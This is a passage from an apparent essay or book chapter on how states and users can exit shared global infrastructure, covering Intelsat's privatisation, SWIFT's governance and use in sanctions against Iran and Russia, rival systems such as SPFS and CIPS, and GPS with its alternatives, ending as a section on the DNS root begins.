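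The Assembly approved privatisation that November. Developing countries made up most of the membership, and each member had one vote, so together they could have blocked it. But they could not have stopped Intelsat's best customers from leaving, and the system would still have faced restrictions in its most important market.

Phillip Lipscy, a political scientist, uses Intelsat as a case in his theory of how outside options change international institutions. The threat of rival systems helped Intelsat's weaker members win better terms in 1971 and lower prices later. But once rivals existed, the strongest members no longer needed a public operator, and the weaker members lost the one they had.

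On 18 July 2001 Intelsat's satellites and contracts passed to a private company, Intelsat, Ltd. The telephone companies that had held investment shares received stock in it, and four private-equity firms bought them out in January 2005 for about $3 billion and also took on the company's debts. Large customers gained a choice of suppliers. Customers in the poorest and worst-connected countries lost the rule of equal rates but got a guarantee, lasting until 2013, that renewing an existing service would cost no more than in 2001. East Africa had no undersea fibre-optic cable until 2009, so its customers depended heavily on that guarantee for eight years.

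The treaty organisation survived as ITSO, to make sure that the company kept its public obligations. ITSO now has 149 member states, which pay no dues. Since July 2025 it has overseen SES, the Luxembourg satellite operator that bought Intelsat. SES has to maintain global coverage and give access without discrimination.

The members' main remaining asset is the set of orbital positions and radio frequencies that governments had registered for the old Intelsat, and they have had trouble keeping it. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* records that they had already lost several positions, and that the government responsible for one at 177 degrees east asked to cancel it four days before a new protection took effect. That protection, in force since January 2017, allows another operator to take over frequencies that the company gives up or misuses, if it accepts the same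 public obligations. ITSO has less leverage over SES itself. Its *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) proposes that SES "should be strongly encouraged" to sign a cooperation agreement.

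## SWIFT since 1973: bank messaging as a means of sanctions

SWIFT's users own it, much as Intelsat's members owned their satellites, but they have had no alternative comparable to the one fibre-optic cable gave Intelsat's members. The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which now writes its name Swift, began with about 240 banks from 15 countries and carried its first messages in 1977. Until then banks mostly sent one another payment instructions by telex, which was slow and required staff to retype and check each message. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, was pressing the foreign banks it dealt with to adopt its own electronic format. Many European banks did not want to depend on an American competitor's system, so they backed one they would own jointly.

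### How a payment travels

Suppose a bakery in Lyon buys an oven from a firm in São Paulo and pays in dollars. The bakery's bank keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, its correspondent. The French bank sends the New York bank a payment instruction over SWIFT, and the New York bank reduces the French bank's balance. If the Brazilian firm's bank also has an account there, the New York bank adds the money to it. If the Brazilian bank uses another New York correspondent, the two American banks settle through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or through CHIPS, a private clearing house. The bank in São Paulo then receives another SWIFT message with the instruction to credit the firm.

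SWIFT never holds the money, so a government could stop this payment either by barring one of the banks from SWIFT or by ordering the New York bank to close the account. It could also threaten to punish the Brazilian bank for accepting the money, which is called a secondary sanction. *The weaponization of global payment infrastructures* (Nölke, 2022) describes secondary sanctions as the most powerful of these measures, because a bank that ignores them risks an enormous fine or the loss of its own access to the American financial system. News reports often describe all of these measures as "cutting a country off from SWIFT".

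### Why a bank stays

About 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories use SWIFT. Suppose a bank exchanges messages with 1,000 of them and is considering an alternative that reaches 150. If each connection is worth 1 a year to the bank, SWIFT is worth V = 1,000 and the alternative A = 150. If new software and training cost S = 50 a year, the cost of exit is 1,000 − 150 + 50 = 900. The bank would stay even if the alternative were faster and free.

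In practice, some connections are worth more than others. If the 150 were the bank's most important partners and accounted for 60 percent of the value, A would be 600 and the cost of exit 450. A bank that trades mainly with one region could therefore leave much more easily than a global bank with the same number of partners.

A bank can also join the alternative and keep SWIFT. Suppose a second connection costs 10 a year because the bank needs it just as a backup. If SWIFT cut the bank off, the backup would save 150 of the 1,000, so it is worth having if the yearly risk of a cut-off is above 10/150, or one in fifteen. A Russian bank might easily have put its risk that high after 2014, while a Dutch bank would have put it close to zero.

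A private monopolist could exploit a cost of exit of 900 by raising its prices, but SWIFT's customers own it and would be overcharging themselves. In a statement to the European Parliament, Swift (2006) reported that its message prices had fallen by more than 80 percent in ten years. Users have complained most about burdens that came from governments.

### Owners, directors and overseers

Countries gain influence over SWIFT as their banks use it more. A country whose banks pay more for messages gets more shares, and its rank by shares decides how many directors it can propose. SWIFT describes a board of 25, in which the six countries with the most shares could propose two directors each, the next ten could propose one each, and all the others together had three seats. China and India got their first directors in 2012, according to WatersTechnology's *Swift Appoints First Indian And Chinese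 Representatives To Board*.

A smaller Supervisory Board was due to take over in October 2026, if regulators approved. Swift's *Supervisory Board* (2026) lists the 15 members shareholders elected in June, who include executives from three American banks, one from Bank of China's Hong Kong subsidiary and the head of India's national payments corporation, but nobody from a Russian bank.

Central banks watch over SWIFT because a long failure could halt payments around the world. The central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, formalised their joint oversight in 1997, according to Financial Forum, a Belgian finance publication. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight. Central banks from the wider G20 take part in a forum that discusses the overseers' conclusions, but a smaller group of G10 central banks decides the oversight strategy. China has a director on SWIFT's board but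 no seat in that smaller group.

The overseers had no legal power to make SWIFT do anything. Van den Heuvel and other Belgian members of parliament proposed a bill to change this, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2024), arguing that oversight based on goodwill had reached its limits for some financial infrastructure. The resulting law, which was due to take effect in early 2026, gives the National Bank of Belgium enforceable powers over matters such as risk management and the independence of board members (Versluys, *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*). It does not give a foreign government or a user any right to contest a cut-off.

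### La Poste and the right to join

The first important challenge to SWIFT came from La Poste, the French post office, which wanted to join. It held accounts for millions of people and wanted to send and receive international payments, but SWIFT's rules limited membership to banks and similar firms. La Poste complained to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law.

The Commission considered that SWIFT had a dominant position because no other network connected banks worldwide, and that denying a competitor access shut that competitor out of the market for international transfers. In October 1997 SWIFT promised to admit any institution that met the general criteria for joining payment systems in the EU, and the Commission then suspended its case.

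La Poste had no votes in SWIFT and no other network it could threaten to join. It won because a regulator had legal power over SWIFT, a Belgian company that couldn't easily move elsewhere, and because the dominance that gave SWIFT its hold over users also exposed it to competition law. SWIFT's promise covered admission but did not protect members whose removal the EU itself ordered, as happened to some Iranian banks fifteen years later.

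### American access to the messages

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Treasury began demanding SWIFT messages in order to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept copies of all its messages at both its operating centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia, so the Treasury could use American subpoenas to get data on payments between two European banks. SWIFT complied, but negotiated limits on the searches and the right to have its own staff monitor them. Its customers did not know until American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006.

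Belgium's privacy commission concluded that September that SWIFT had broken Belgian law. The central banks that oversaw SWIFT had known about the subpoenas since 2002 but considered them outside their responsibility. The European Central Bank (2007) explained that SWIFT was "a messaging provider and not a payment system" and that oversight focused on matters such as technical security and reliability. None of the parties involved had been responsible for protecting the people whose payments the Treasury was searching.

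SWIFT then built a new centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it stopped storing messages between European users in Virginia. US subpoenas no longer reached those messages, so Washington had to ask for Europe's agreement. EU governments signed an interim deal in November 2009, one day before the European Parliament gained the power to veto such agreements. Parliament rejected the deal on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196.

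The Parliament approved a revised agreement on 8 July by 484 votes to 109. The new text required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request, and allowed the EU to place an official in Washington to monitor the searches. Europol's data-protection inspectors reported in 2011 that the requests had been too general to check properly and that Europol had approved them all. In October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that American intelligence was also spying on SWIFT directly, the Parliament voted to ask for the agreement to be suspended. Only the Commission could propose a suspension, and it declined to do so.

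European institutions achieved more than individual banks could have, but only after SWIFT moved the data out of the United States, which gave the European Parliament an agreement it could veto. Its veto won some supervision of the programme, though Washington still got most of the messages it wanted.

### Iran, 2012 and 2018

In 2012 an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran to evade sanctions. The US Senate banking committee approved a bill that would have allowed penalties against SWIFT. SWIFT signalled that it would carry out whatever the EU and the United States decided. The EU then banned messaging services for sanctioned Iranian banks, and in March 2012 SWIFT disconnected 24 Iranian institutions, according to Nölke. SWIFT's chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". In 2017 SWIFT disconnected the last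 North Korean banks.

Iran's exports of crude oil fell by about half between 2011 and 2013, but the cut-off was one of several causes. The EU had also stopped buying Iranian oil, and foreign banks risked American penalties if they did significant business with Iran's central bank. The period after the 2015 nuclear agreement gives better evidence that access to SWIFT was of little use without banks willing to act on the messages. Many Iranian banks returned to the network in early 2016, yet the large European banks still refused most Iranian business. The United States had kept its ban on Iranian payments through New York, and the French bank BNP Paribas had paid a fine of almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank complained that the country had gained "almost nothing" from the agreement.

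When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU remained in it and told European companies not to comply with the renewed American sanctions. SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks that November, after the US Treasury warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions. SWIFT said it did so for the stability of the global financial system.

SWIFT's suspension of Iranian banks in 2018 is a difficult case for Farrell and Newman's view that Washington and its allies need to agree before they can cut a country off from bank messaging. The EU had legally ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012, but in 2018 it gave no such order and opposed the policy, and Washington still got the result it wanted. This may be because SWIFT's directors work for banks that need access to dollars, so the American threat of sanctions put pressure on the people who would have had to resist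 it.

### Russian banks since 2022

Western governments considered cutting Russia off from SWIFT after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Alexei Kudrin, a former Russian finance minister, estimated then that this could cost Russia 5 percent of its output in a year. After Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March, including VTB, the second largest. It spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, which handled payments for the oil and gas that Europe was still buying. Sberbank, which had about a third of Russia's banking assets, lost access in June.

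Russia's output fell by 1 to 2 percent in 2022. Kudrin had assumed that the whole country would be cut off, but most of the roughly 300 Russian institutions on SWIFT were still connected at the end of the year. High energy prices also supported the economy. His forecast therefore remains untested, but the outcome doesn't support the popular description of a SWIFT ban as a "nuclear option".

Sberbank's case shows why the effect of losing SWIFT is hard to separate from the effects of other sanctions. Nölke notes that the United States had barred American banks from acting as Sberbank's correspondents by April 2022, two months before Sberbank lost SWIFT. Sberbank had therefore already lost its dollar business, and an EU asset freeze stopped its euro business about five weeks after the SWIFT cutoff, in July. Its profit fell by more than three-quarters that year, then reached a record in 2023,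 because most of its customers are in Russia and pay one another through Russian systems.

Constantin Drott, Stefan Goldbach and Volker Nitsch (2022) studied TARGET2, the system through which the euro area's central banks settled large payments. They found that transactions with the ten Russian banks that SWIFT had disconnected by then almost completely stopped. But the EU and its allies had also frozen the assets of most of these banks or banned dealings with them, and a freeze makes a payment illegal however the bank sends the instruction. The study therefore measures the effect of the combined sanctions better than the effect of losing SWIFT alone.

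A bank that loses only SWIFT can still send instructions by email or encrypted telegram, as Nölke points out, if its partners are willing to check them by hand. This costs more and makes mistakes more likely, so it suits a few large payments better than thousands of small ones. The EU's later decisions suggest that it found the messaging ban too weak. After disconnecting 13 more regional banks in February 2025, it replaced the messaging ban on all 23 disconnected banks that July with a ban on any transaction, and imposed the same ban on 22 others.

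Secondary sanctions came later and had a clearer effect on trade with countries that had not joined the West's measures. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order threatening sanctions on foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks began to delay or refuse payments from Russia. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were almost 16 percent lower than a year earlier, the first year-on-year fall since mid-2022, and Russian importers complained for months about payments that took weeks. The Chinese banks could exchange messages with Russia without SWIFT, but they held back because they did not want to lose their dollar business.

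### Russia's SPFS

Russia's central bank began building its System for Transfer of Financial Messages, SPFS, after the threats of 2014. It resembles SWIFT and carries only messages. In 2020 it had about 400 users, only 23 of them foreign banks. The central bank stopped publishing their names in 2022 to protect them from sanctions, but it counted 159 foreign users in 20 countries at the start of 2024.

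SPFS has been most useful inside Russia, where banks that lost SWIFT could keep messaging one another. It does not solve the problem of which currency to use in foreign trade. Russia and India, for example, arranged to trade in rupees, but the oil Russia sold was worth far more than the Indian goods it could find to buy. Russia had little use for the leftover rupees, and in 2023 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that billions of them had piled up in Indian banks.

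Software is probably a small part of what it costs a foreign bank to join SPFS. In June 2024 the EU barred European banks abroad from connecting to the system, and that November the US Treasury warned that joining it could lead to sanctions. In the invented example, a backup connection cost 10 a year. If joining also brought a 1 percent yearly chance of losing connections worth 1,000, the expected cost would double to 20. The West can therefore make SPFS more expensive for a bank in Turkey or India without interfering with its technology.

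### Europe's INSTEX

France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX) in January 2019 to keep some trade with Iran going. INSTEX tried to avoid sending money between Europe and Iran. If a German company sold medicine to Iran for €1 million and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios for the same amount, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller, and a counterpart to INSTEX in Iran would have the medicine's importer pay the pistachio grower.

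INSTEX could work only if trade was roughly balanced, but Iran could sell Europe little besides oil, which INSTEX never handled. Large companies would not use it because they had more to lose in the United States than they could earn in Iran, and the founders said Iran's government also obstructed its use. Six other European states had become shareholders by March 2020, when its only known transaction paid for medical goods worth about €500,000. The shareholders decided to close it in 2023.

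INSTEX had only a handful of staff, so its failure cost little money. The governments of rich countries had built a channel that American sanctions did not technically block, but it attracted almost nobody because companies still feared Washington.

### China's CIPS

The Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, is a more serious alternative because it both carries messages and settles payments. China launched it in October 2015 to handle payments in yuan. Direct participants hold accounts with CIPS and have its terminals. Indirect participants, which include most of the foreign banks, reach it through a direct participant, much as the bank in Lyon reached the dollar through New York.

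CIPS had about 1,370 participants in February 2023 and around 1,700 by mid-2025, fewer than 200 of them direct. It processed 175 trillion yuan in 2024, about 43 percent more than the year before. That is roughly $100 billion per working day, compared with about $1.8 trillion for CHIPS. Most foreign banks without a CIPS terminal use SWIFT to send their instructions to a direct participant, so CIPS is less independent than its number of participants suggests. Nölke reported in 2022 that CIPS still relied on SWIFT for most of its cross-border messages but could run without it.

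China can therefore use SWIFT in normal times and keep a second route for an emergency. Several Russian banks had joined CIPS as indirect participants before 2022, so they could keep paying Chinese partners. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that the yuan's share of Russia's import invoices rose from 3 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2022. This is probably the clearest measured sign that sanctions pushed trade into another currency, though Russia had few other choices.

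CIPS has its own drawbacks. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, so a foreign bank cannot invest or convert a large yuan balance as freely as dollars. And the People's Bank of China supervises the system, so a state that switched to it to escape Western sanctions would be exposed to Chinese ones.

Nölke expected central bank digital currencies to pose the greatest challenge, because banks could exchange them directly, without SWIFT or correspondent banks. China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have tested a platform for this called mBridge. By late 2025 it had handled about $55 billion in total, which CHIPS settles in well under an hour on a normal working day. Nearly all of mBridge's volume was in digital yuan.

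### Do cut-offs weaken SWIFT?

Nölke argues that Western governments have to choose between treating SWIFT as a public good and using it as a weapon, because every cut-off encourages other states to build alternatives. The history of SPFS supports him. Russia started it in response to a threat that the West made in 2014 but did not carry out then, and by 2022 Russian banks had a substitute for domestic payments. The threat may have weakened the sanctions that the West imposed eight years later.

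CIPS fits the argument less well. China's central bank decided to build it in April 2012, before anyone proposed cutting off Russia, and its main purpose was to promote the yuan. The Iranian cut-off a month earlier may have made the project seem more urgent but probably did not cause it. Nölke also mentions that the dollar's share of the world's official reserves fell from 71 to 59 percent between 1999 and 2021, but that decline began long before any cut-off, and reserves are different from payment messages.

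Use of SWIFT has kept growing. It carried a record of just over 20 million messages on one day in May 2012, two months after the Iranian cut-off, according to Finextra's *Swift adds seven board members*. The daily average was about 42 million in 2021 and more than 50 million in 2024. The yuan accounted for only about 3 percent of the value of payments over SWIFT in 2025, against nearly half for the dollar, though these figures omit yuan payments made outside SWIFT. Russia had sent only about 1.5 percent of SWIFT's messages, so the loss had little effect on the network.

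Leaving SWIFT can still become easier while its traffic grows. Thousands of banks could connect to CIPS as a backup while sending more messages over SWIFT every year, and the traffic figures would not reveal the change until a crisis. The difficulty of leaving has fallen most for banks that trade heavily with China or Russia. For a bank with partners all over the world, CIPS still looks like the alternative that reaches 150 out of 1,000. A Western threat to cut off a small, isolated country is therefore probably as strong as it was in 2012. The threat to cut off China is weaker than it was, but it was never very credible, because China's trading partners would also lose so much.

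Nölke suggested that after a peace settlement in Ukraine, Western governments could formally promise to stop using SWIFT for sanctions. A promise from the EU would carry some weight, since SWIFT is subject to EU law. But in 2018 SWIFT suspended Iranian banks against the EU's wishes, so China and India would have little reason to scrap their alternatives to SWIFT unless the United States made the same promise and they believed it.

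## GPS since 1983: a free signal and the systems built beside it

The United States military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) but doesn't know who uses its civilian signal. About thirty satellites broadcast the signal, and anyone can use it without registering or signing anything. Receivers send nothing back, so the military can't search users' data through GPS as the US Treasury searches SWIFT messages. SWIFT can disconnect a bank because it knows which banks are on its network, but the military can't easily cut off one foreign company from GPS. It can, however, disrupt the signal for everyone in a region, and foreign users have no contract to sue under and no vote on the decision.

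### Position and time

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver compares the time of sending with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light. Its own cheap clock is slightly wrong, so the distance it measures to satellite i is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error in the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and b is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs four satellites.

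Solving for b also gives the receiver the precise time. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so fixing a position to within three metres requires fixing the time to within about ten nanoseconds. For a receiver bolted to a telephone mast, x is already known, and a single satellite is enough to get the time. Much equipment that never moves therefore depends on GPS for timing.

### The offer of 1983 and the end of degradation

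On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. On 16 September, in a statement that the Reagan Library reproduces, the White House offered to let civilian aircraft use GPS once it was operational, which it expected in 1988. The full system was not ready until 1995. Washington made the offer on its own, without a treaty, so it kept the right to set the terms.

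One of those terms was that civilians got a worse signal. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the military altered the satellites' clock signals and orbital data in a coded way that only authorised users could undo. *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a US government briefing note, puts the resulting horizontal error at about 100 metres (95 percent of the time), equivalent to a clock error of roughly 330 nanoseconds. The Coast Guard, another part of the same government, broadcast corrections that removed most of the error for ships near American coasts.

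The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal at midnight on 1 May 2000. Clinton (2000) said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that civilian users would be able to fix their positions up to ten times more accurately. The error fell to 10–20 metres or less, and nobody had to buy a new receiver. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put the number of GPS users at more than 4 million and credited the system's dominance to the American policy of giving away both the signal and the specification for building receivers.

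Clinton justified the change on military grounds, saying the United States had shown that it could deny GPS in one region without degrading it everywhere. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reports a theory that the aim was to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. Europe was also planning a rival system by then. But in 1996, three years before the European Commission formally proposed that system, Clinton had promised to end the degradation by 2006, so competition probably explains at most why he ended it early.

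Foreign users have had to rely on American promises ever since. Federal law requires the Defense Department to provide the civilian service worldwide "free of direct user fees", and the same section of the U.S. Code also requires it to develop ways of preventing hostile use "in a particular area". In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature that degrades the civilian signal, according to its page on *Selective Availability*. This is a stronger commitment than a policy statement, because a later president cannot switch on a feature that the satellites lack, but it does not stop the United States from denying the signal in a particular region.

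### The hidden clock

Mobile networks use GPS time to synchronize their base stations, which lets them carry more traffic on the same radio spectrum. O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, estimated that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, half of it in telecommunications. They recommended treating the total as a rough order of magnitude, with a range of $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

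Electricity companies use the time signal from GPS to compare measurements taken at the same instant in distant parts of the grid, which helps them spot trouble before it spreads. Banks and exchanges use it to timestamp trades. O'Connor and colleagues found that finance had adopted GPS because it was reliable and available everywhere, although it was far more precise than the industry needed.

These users often don't know they depend on GPS until it goes wrong. In January 2016 a satellite due for retirement caused others to broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 microseconds. The error was in the figures that convert GPS time to the world's standard time, so navigation was unaffected, but some telecoms and broadcasting equipment raised alarms or failed.

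The harm from an outage depends largely on "holdover", which is how long a local clock stays accurate enough without the satellites. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) found that British stock exchanges and high-frequency traders had good enough clocks to get through a week without loss. (GNSS, for global navigation satellite systems, covers GPS and its foreign counterparts.) So an industry can use GPS time constantly and still have a low cost of leaving it, if it has paid for good clocks.

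### What an outage would cost

The best-known American estimate comes from the same 2019 study, which the research institute RTI International carried out for the US government. Its researchers interviewed about 200 specialists and asked what each industry could fall back on at short notice. O'Connor and Gallaher (2019) put the loss from a 30-day outage at $30.3 billion, or about $1 billion a day. Maritime industries accounted for $10.4 billion, mostly because of disruption at ports, and telecommunications for $9.8 billion. Fixed-line networks would barely be affected, but mobile networks would get steadily worse over the month.

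A 30-day GPS outage could cost as much as $45 billion if it happened during spring planting, according to RTI International's *New report reveals economic benefits*. No GPS outage before the report had lasted a full day. The Department of Commerce chose the 30-day period, so the estimate doesn't show how likely such an outage is.

Flytkjær and Sabri's 2021 study for the UK Space Agency, which used economic data from 2019, estimated that an outage would cost Britain £7.6 billion over seven days and £1.4 billion over 24 hours. Emergency services would account for £3.5 billion of the seven-day figure, because callers would be harder to find and ambulances would arrive later. Road transport would account for £1.7 billion and shipping for £1.5 billion.

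The British loss is about £1.1 billion a day, or roughly $1.4 billion at 2019 exchange rates. That is nearly 40 percent more than the American loss, in an economy less than a seventh of the size. Britain is unlikely to be that much more dependent on satellite navigation. The American study left out emergency services, which make up almost half of the British total, and it averaged its losses over a month in which ports and drivers would have time to adapt.

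The British study also shows how much worse a sudden loss is than a planned departure. Flytkjær and Sabri valued satellite navigation at £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week, compared with a world that had developed the best possible alternative instead. Losing the signal without warning would cost 29 times as much per week, because users would have only the alternatives already available.

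Their estimate for farming shows how they calculated losses and where the method is weak. Satellite guidance cuts the overlap between a tractor's passes from 30 centimetres to 4, which saves fuel, seed and labour worth £10.1 million a week. A farmer who has steered by satellite for a decade would do worse without it than one who never had it, so they assumed twice the old overlap and doubled the loss to £20.2 million. They then assumed that a week's outage would cost 13 percent of one season's cereal crop, or £158.9 million, and added £44.5 million for food processors. The total is £223.6 million. Most of it depends on the assumption that losing guidance for one week harms a crop as much as losing it for the whole season, so it looks too high for most weeks of the year.

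Other omissions lower the figures. Both studies leave out military uses. The American one also leaves out aviation and railways, and the British one gives no figure for energy. Flytkjær and Sabri warn that the people they interviewed may have been reluctant to admit weaknesses.

Neither study, however, estimates the cost of losing GPS alone. Both assume that the American, Russian, European and Chinese satellites all fail together. A government assessing what Washington could do to it needs the GPS-only figure, which for many users is much smaller.

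### Leaving by adding

Europe and China reduced their dependence on GPS without asking anyone to stop using it. The European Commission proposed its own system, Galileo, in 1999. A plan to share the cost with private investors collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers funded Galileo instead. The EU budgeted about €3.4 billion for 2007–2013, €7 billion for 2014–2020 and €9 billion for 2021–2027. The total of nearly €20 billion includes a smaller system that improves the accuracy of satellite signals over Europe. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, seventeen years after the proposal.

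China began work on BeiDou in 1994, offered a service to the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and completed its global system in July 2020. It has published no full account of the cost, which press reports at the time put at about $10 billion. A retired Chinese officer later blamed a loss of GPS for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996, but nobody has confirmed the story, and work on BeiDou had begun two years earlier.

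For this money, each got an open signal that the United States can't switch off and an encrypted one that it controls itself. Europe's encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, is for governments and emergency services, and the EU decides who gets the decryption keys.

The United States opposed Galileo at first, partly because an enemy could use it while American forces were jamming GPS. In 2004 the two sides agreed to arrange their signals so that the United States could jam Galileo's open signal over a battlefield without jamming its own military signal. They also agreed to make their civilian signals work together. The United States earns nothing from GPS users, so it loses nothing when their phones also use Galileo. In Katz and Shapiro's model, by contrast, a dominant network would tend to resist compatibility because its firm has customers to lose.

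Network effects are also weaker in satellite navigation than in bank messaging. A bank on a Russian or Chinese alternative to SWIFT can reach only the other banks that have joined it, whereas a Galileo receiver finds its position equally well whether or not anyone else owns one. A new system does need chip-makers to support it, and once they did, ordinary phones could receive all four global systems at almost no extra cost. For a phone user, A is now nearly equal to V and S is close to zero.

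Adding systems also protects users against operator errors, though two systems are not always enough. On 1 April 2014 GLONASS, the Russian system, broadcast wrong satellite positions. In Asia, receivers that also picked up BeiDou excluded GLONASS because the other two systems agreed. In Europe, where only GPS and GLONASS were available, receivers had no third system to compare them with, and Flytkjær and Sabri report that some jumped between two positions while others averaged them. When Galileo went down for six days in July 2019, receivers that used several systems could continue with the others.

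The users with the most to lose if GPS fails have gained least from the systems built beside it. Flytkjær and Sabri found that GPS-only receivers persisted in aviation and shipping, where regulations specified them, and in the timing equipment of banks, telephone companies and power grids, which buy for the long term and prefer designs with a long safety record. A country's cost of leaving GPS therefore depends heavily on how soon it replaces old equipment.

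Even in the United States, which operates GPS, Congress wanted the military to have an alternative if an enemy attacked the system. Since 2018, American law has required new military GPS terminals to be able to receive Galileo and Japan's regional system as well, unless the defense secretary grants a waiver.

### Britain outside Galileo

Britain helped to pay for Galileo, and British firms built important parts of the satellites. But EU rules restricted work on the security of the encrypted service to member states, and after the Brexit referendum the Commission held Britain to those rules, which it had helped to write. Britain could have applied to use the service as an outsider, but Theresa May's government decided that its armed forces should not rely on a system whose security they could not inspect. At the end of 2018 it announced that Britain would not use the encrypted service for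 defence or critical infrastructure. British phones kept using Galileo's open signal.

The UK government set aside £92 million in August 2018 for an 18-month study of a British satellite navigation system. The encyclopaedia article *United Kingdom Global Navigation Satellite System* gives a projected cost of £5 billion, a figure widely quoted at the time. On 24 September 2020, the government announced that the programme would end that month.

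The plan was hard to justify. A £5 billion system that lasted fifteen years would cost about £333 million a year before running costs. A week without satellite navigation would cost £7.6 billion, so the system would have to prevent one such outage roughly every 23 years to break even. Very few events would disable the American, Russian, European and Chinese systems but spare a British one. The only realistic accidental cause that Flytkjær and Sabri identify is an extreme solar storm, which has a probability of about 0.7 percent a year and would hit British satellites too. Britain also had a good alternative, since its forces could already use GPS's encrypted military signal as an American ally. A national system would mainly have protected it against a breakdown of that alliance, and in 2020 ministers evidently didn't think this was worth £5 billion.

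The UK Space Agency then ran a smaller research programme, which between October 2020 and November 2021 studied ten ways of providing positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) from space, according to its *Space-based PNT Technical Concepts*. The government had also bought a stake in OneWeb, a satellite internet company, and some commentators took the investment for a Galileo substitute. Alec James, a spokesman for the agency, told eoPortal that navigation was never the reason for it, though the satellites might add some resilience.

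Since 2023 British policy has focused on coping with temporary losses of satellite signals. The UK government's *Positioning navigation and timing overview* lists better clocks, tougher receivers and a ground-based radio system called eLoran, and proposes replacing the European correction service that Britain lost when it left the EU. The government has not ruled out building its own regional satellite system. In November 2025 it announced about £155 million for this work, including £71 million for eLoran.

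### Jamming and ground-based backups

Extra satellites help if an operator withdraws its signal, but they help much less against a nearby transmitter. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so a jammer at 10 kilometres is 2,000 times closer. Because radio power falls with the square of distance, each watt the jammer transmits arrives about 4 million times stronger. All the systems use similar frequencies, so a jammer can block them all at once. Spoofing, the broadcast of false signals to make a receiver report the wrong place, is harder to do to several systems at once. Flytkjær and Sabri report that professional testers avoid this difficulty by jamming everything and then imitating only the basic GPS signal.

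GPS interference has become routine near several conflicts. Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports of it from aircraft by late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. The Baltic states blamed Russia. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference scrambled the positions of nearly a thousand ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf, according to Windward, a maritime analytics company. Flytkjær and Sabri estimated that jamming GPS at the port of Dover for 24 hours could delay up to £334 million of trade.

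Galileo's separate operator has given civilians one defence against spoofing. In July 2025 the EU brought into service a free feature that lets a receiver check whether a navigation message came from a Galileo satellite. It can expose many spoofed signals but cannot restore a jammed signal.

The older alternative is eLoran, an update of a wartime technology that fixes positions using powerful low-frequency transmitters on the ground, whose signals are much harder to jam. O'Connor and Gallaher put its accuracy at 8–20 metres for position and 10–50 nanoseconds for time, compared with 10 nanoseconds for GPS, so it would be accurate enough for most telephone networks and ships. Britain already broadcasts an eLoran timing signal from Anthorn in Cumbria, according to GPS World's *With new space program, UK continues march to more holistic PNT* (2020), but a ship needs signals from several stations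 to find its position.

The United States closed its own Loran stations in 2010 to save money. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for GPS time within two years, subject to funding that Congress then did not provide. Part of the difficulty is that the GPS signal is free. A telephone company that buys a backup pays for it every year, while a competitor that relies on GPS alone pays nothing and looks just as reliable until the signal fails.

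## The DNS root since 1998: how users gained the right to replace the operator

Governments that distrusted GPS launched their own satellites, and a phone can now combine the signals of all four global systems. A second root for the domain name system would cost far less to build than a second GPS. But a phone can't combine two roots, because they might give different addresses for the same name. Nearly everyone therefore uses one root, coordinated by the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in 1998.

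### From a name to an address

Computers find one another by numerical addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into those addresses. Suppose a student in Nairobi opens the Louvre's website, louvre.fr. Her phone sends the name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to her internet provider. The resolver contacts a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers for .fr. Those servers, run by the French association Afnic, direct the resolver to the Louvre's servers, which return the website's address. The resolver stores each answer and can keep the root's answer about .fr for two days, so most people would not notice if the root failed for an hour.

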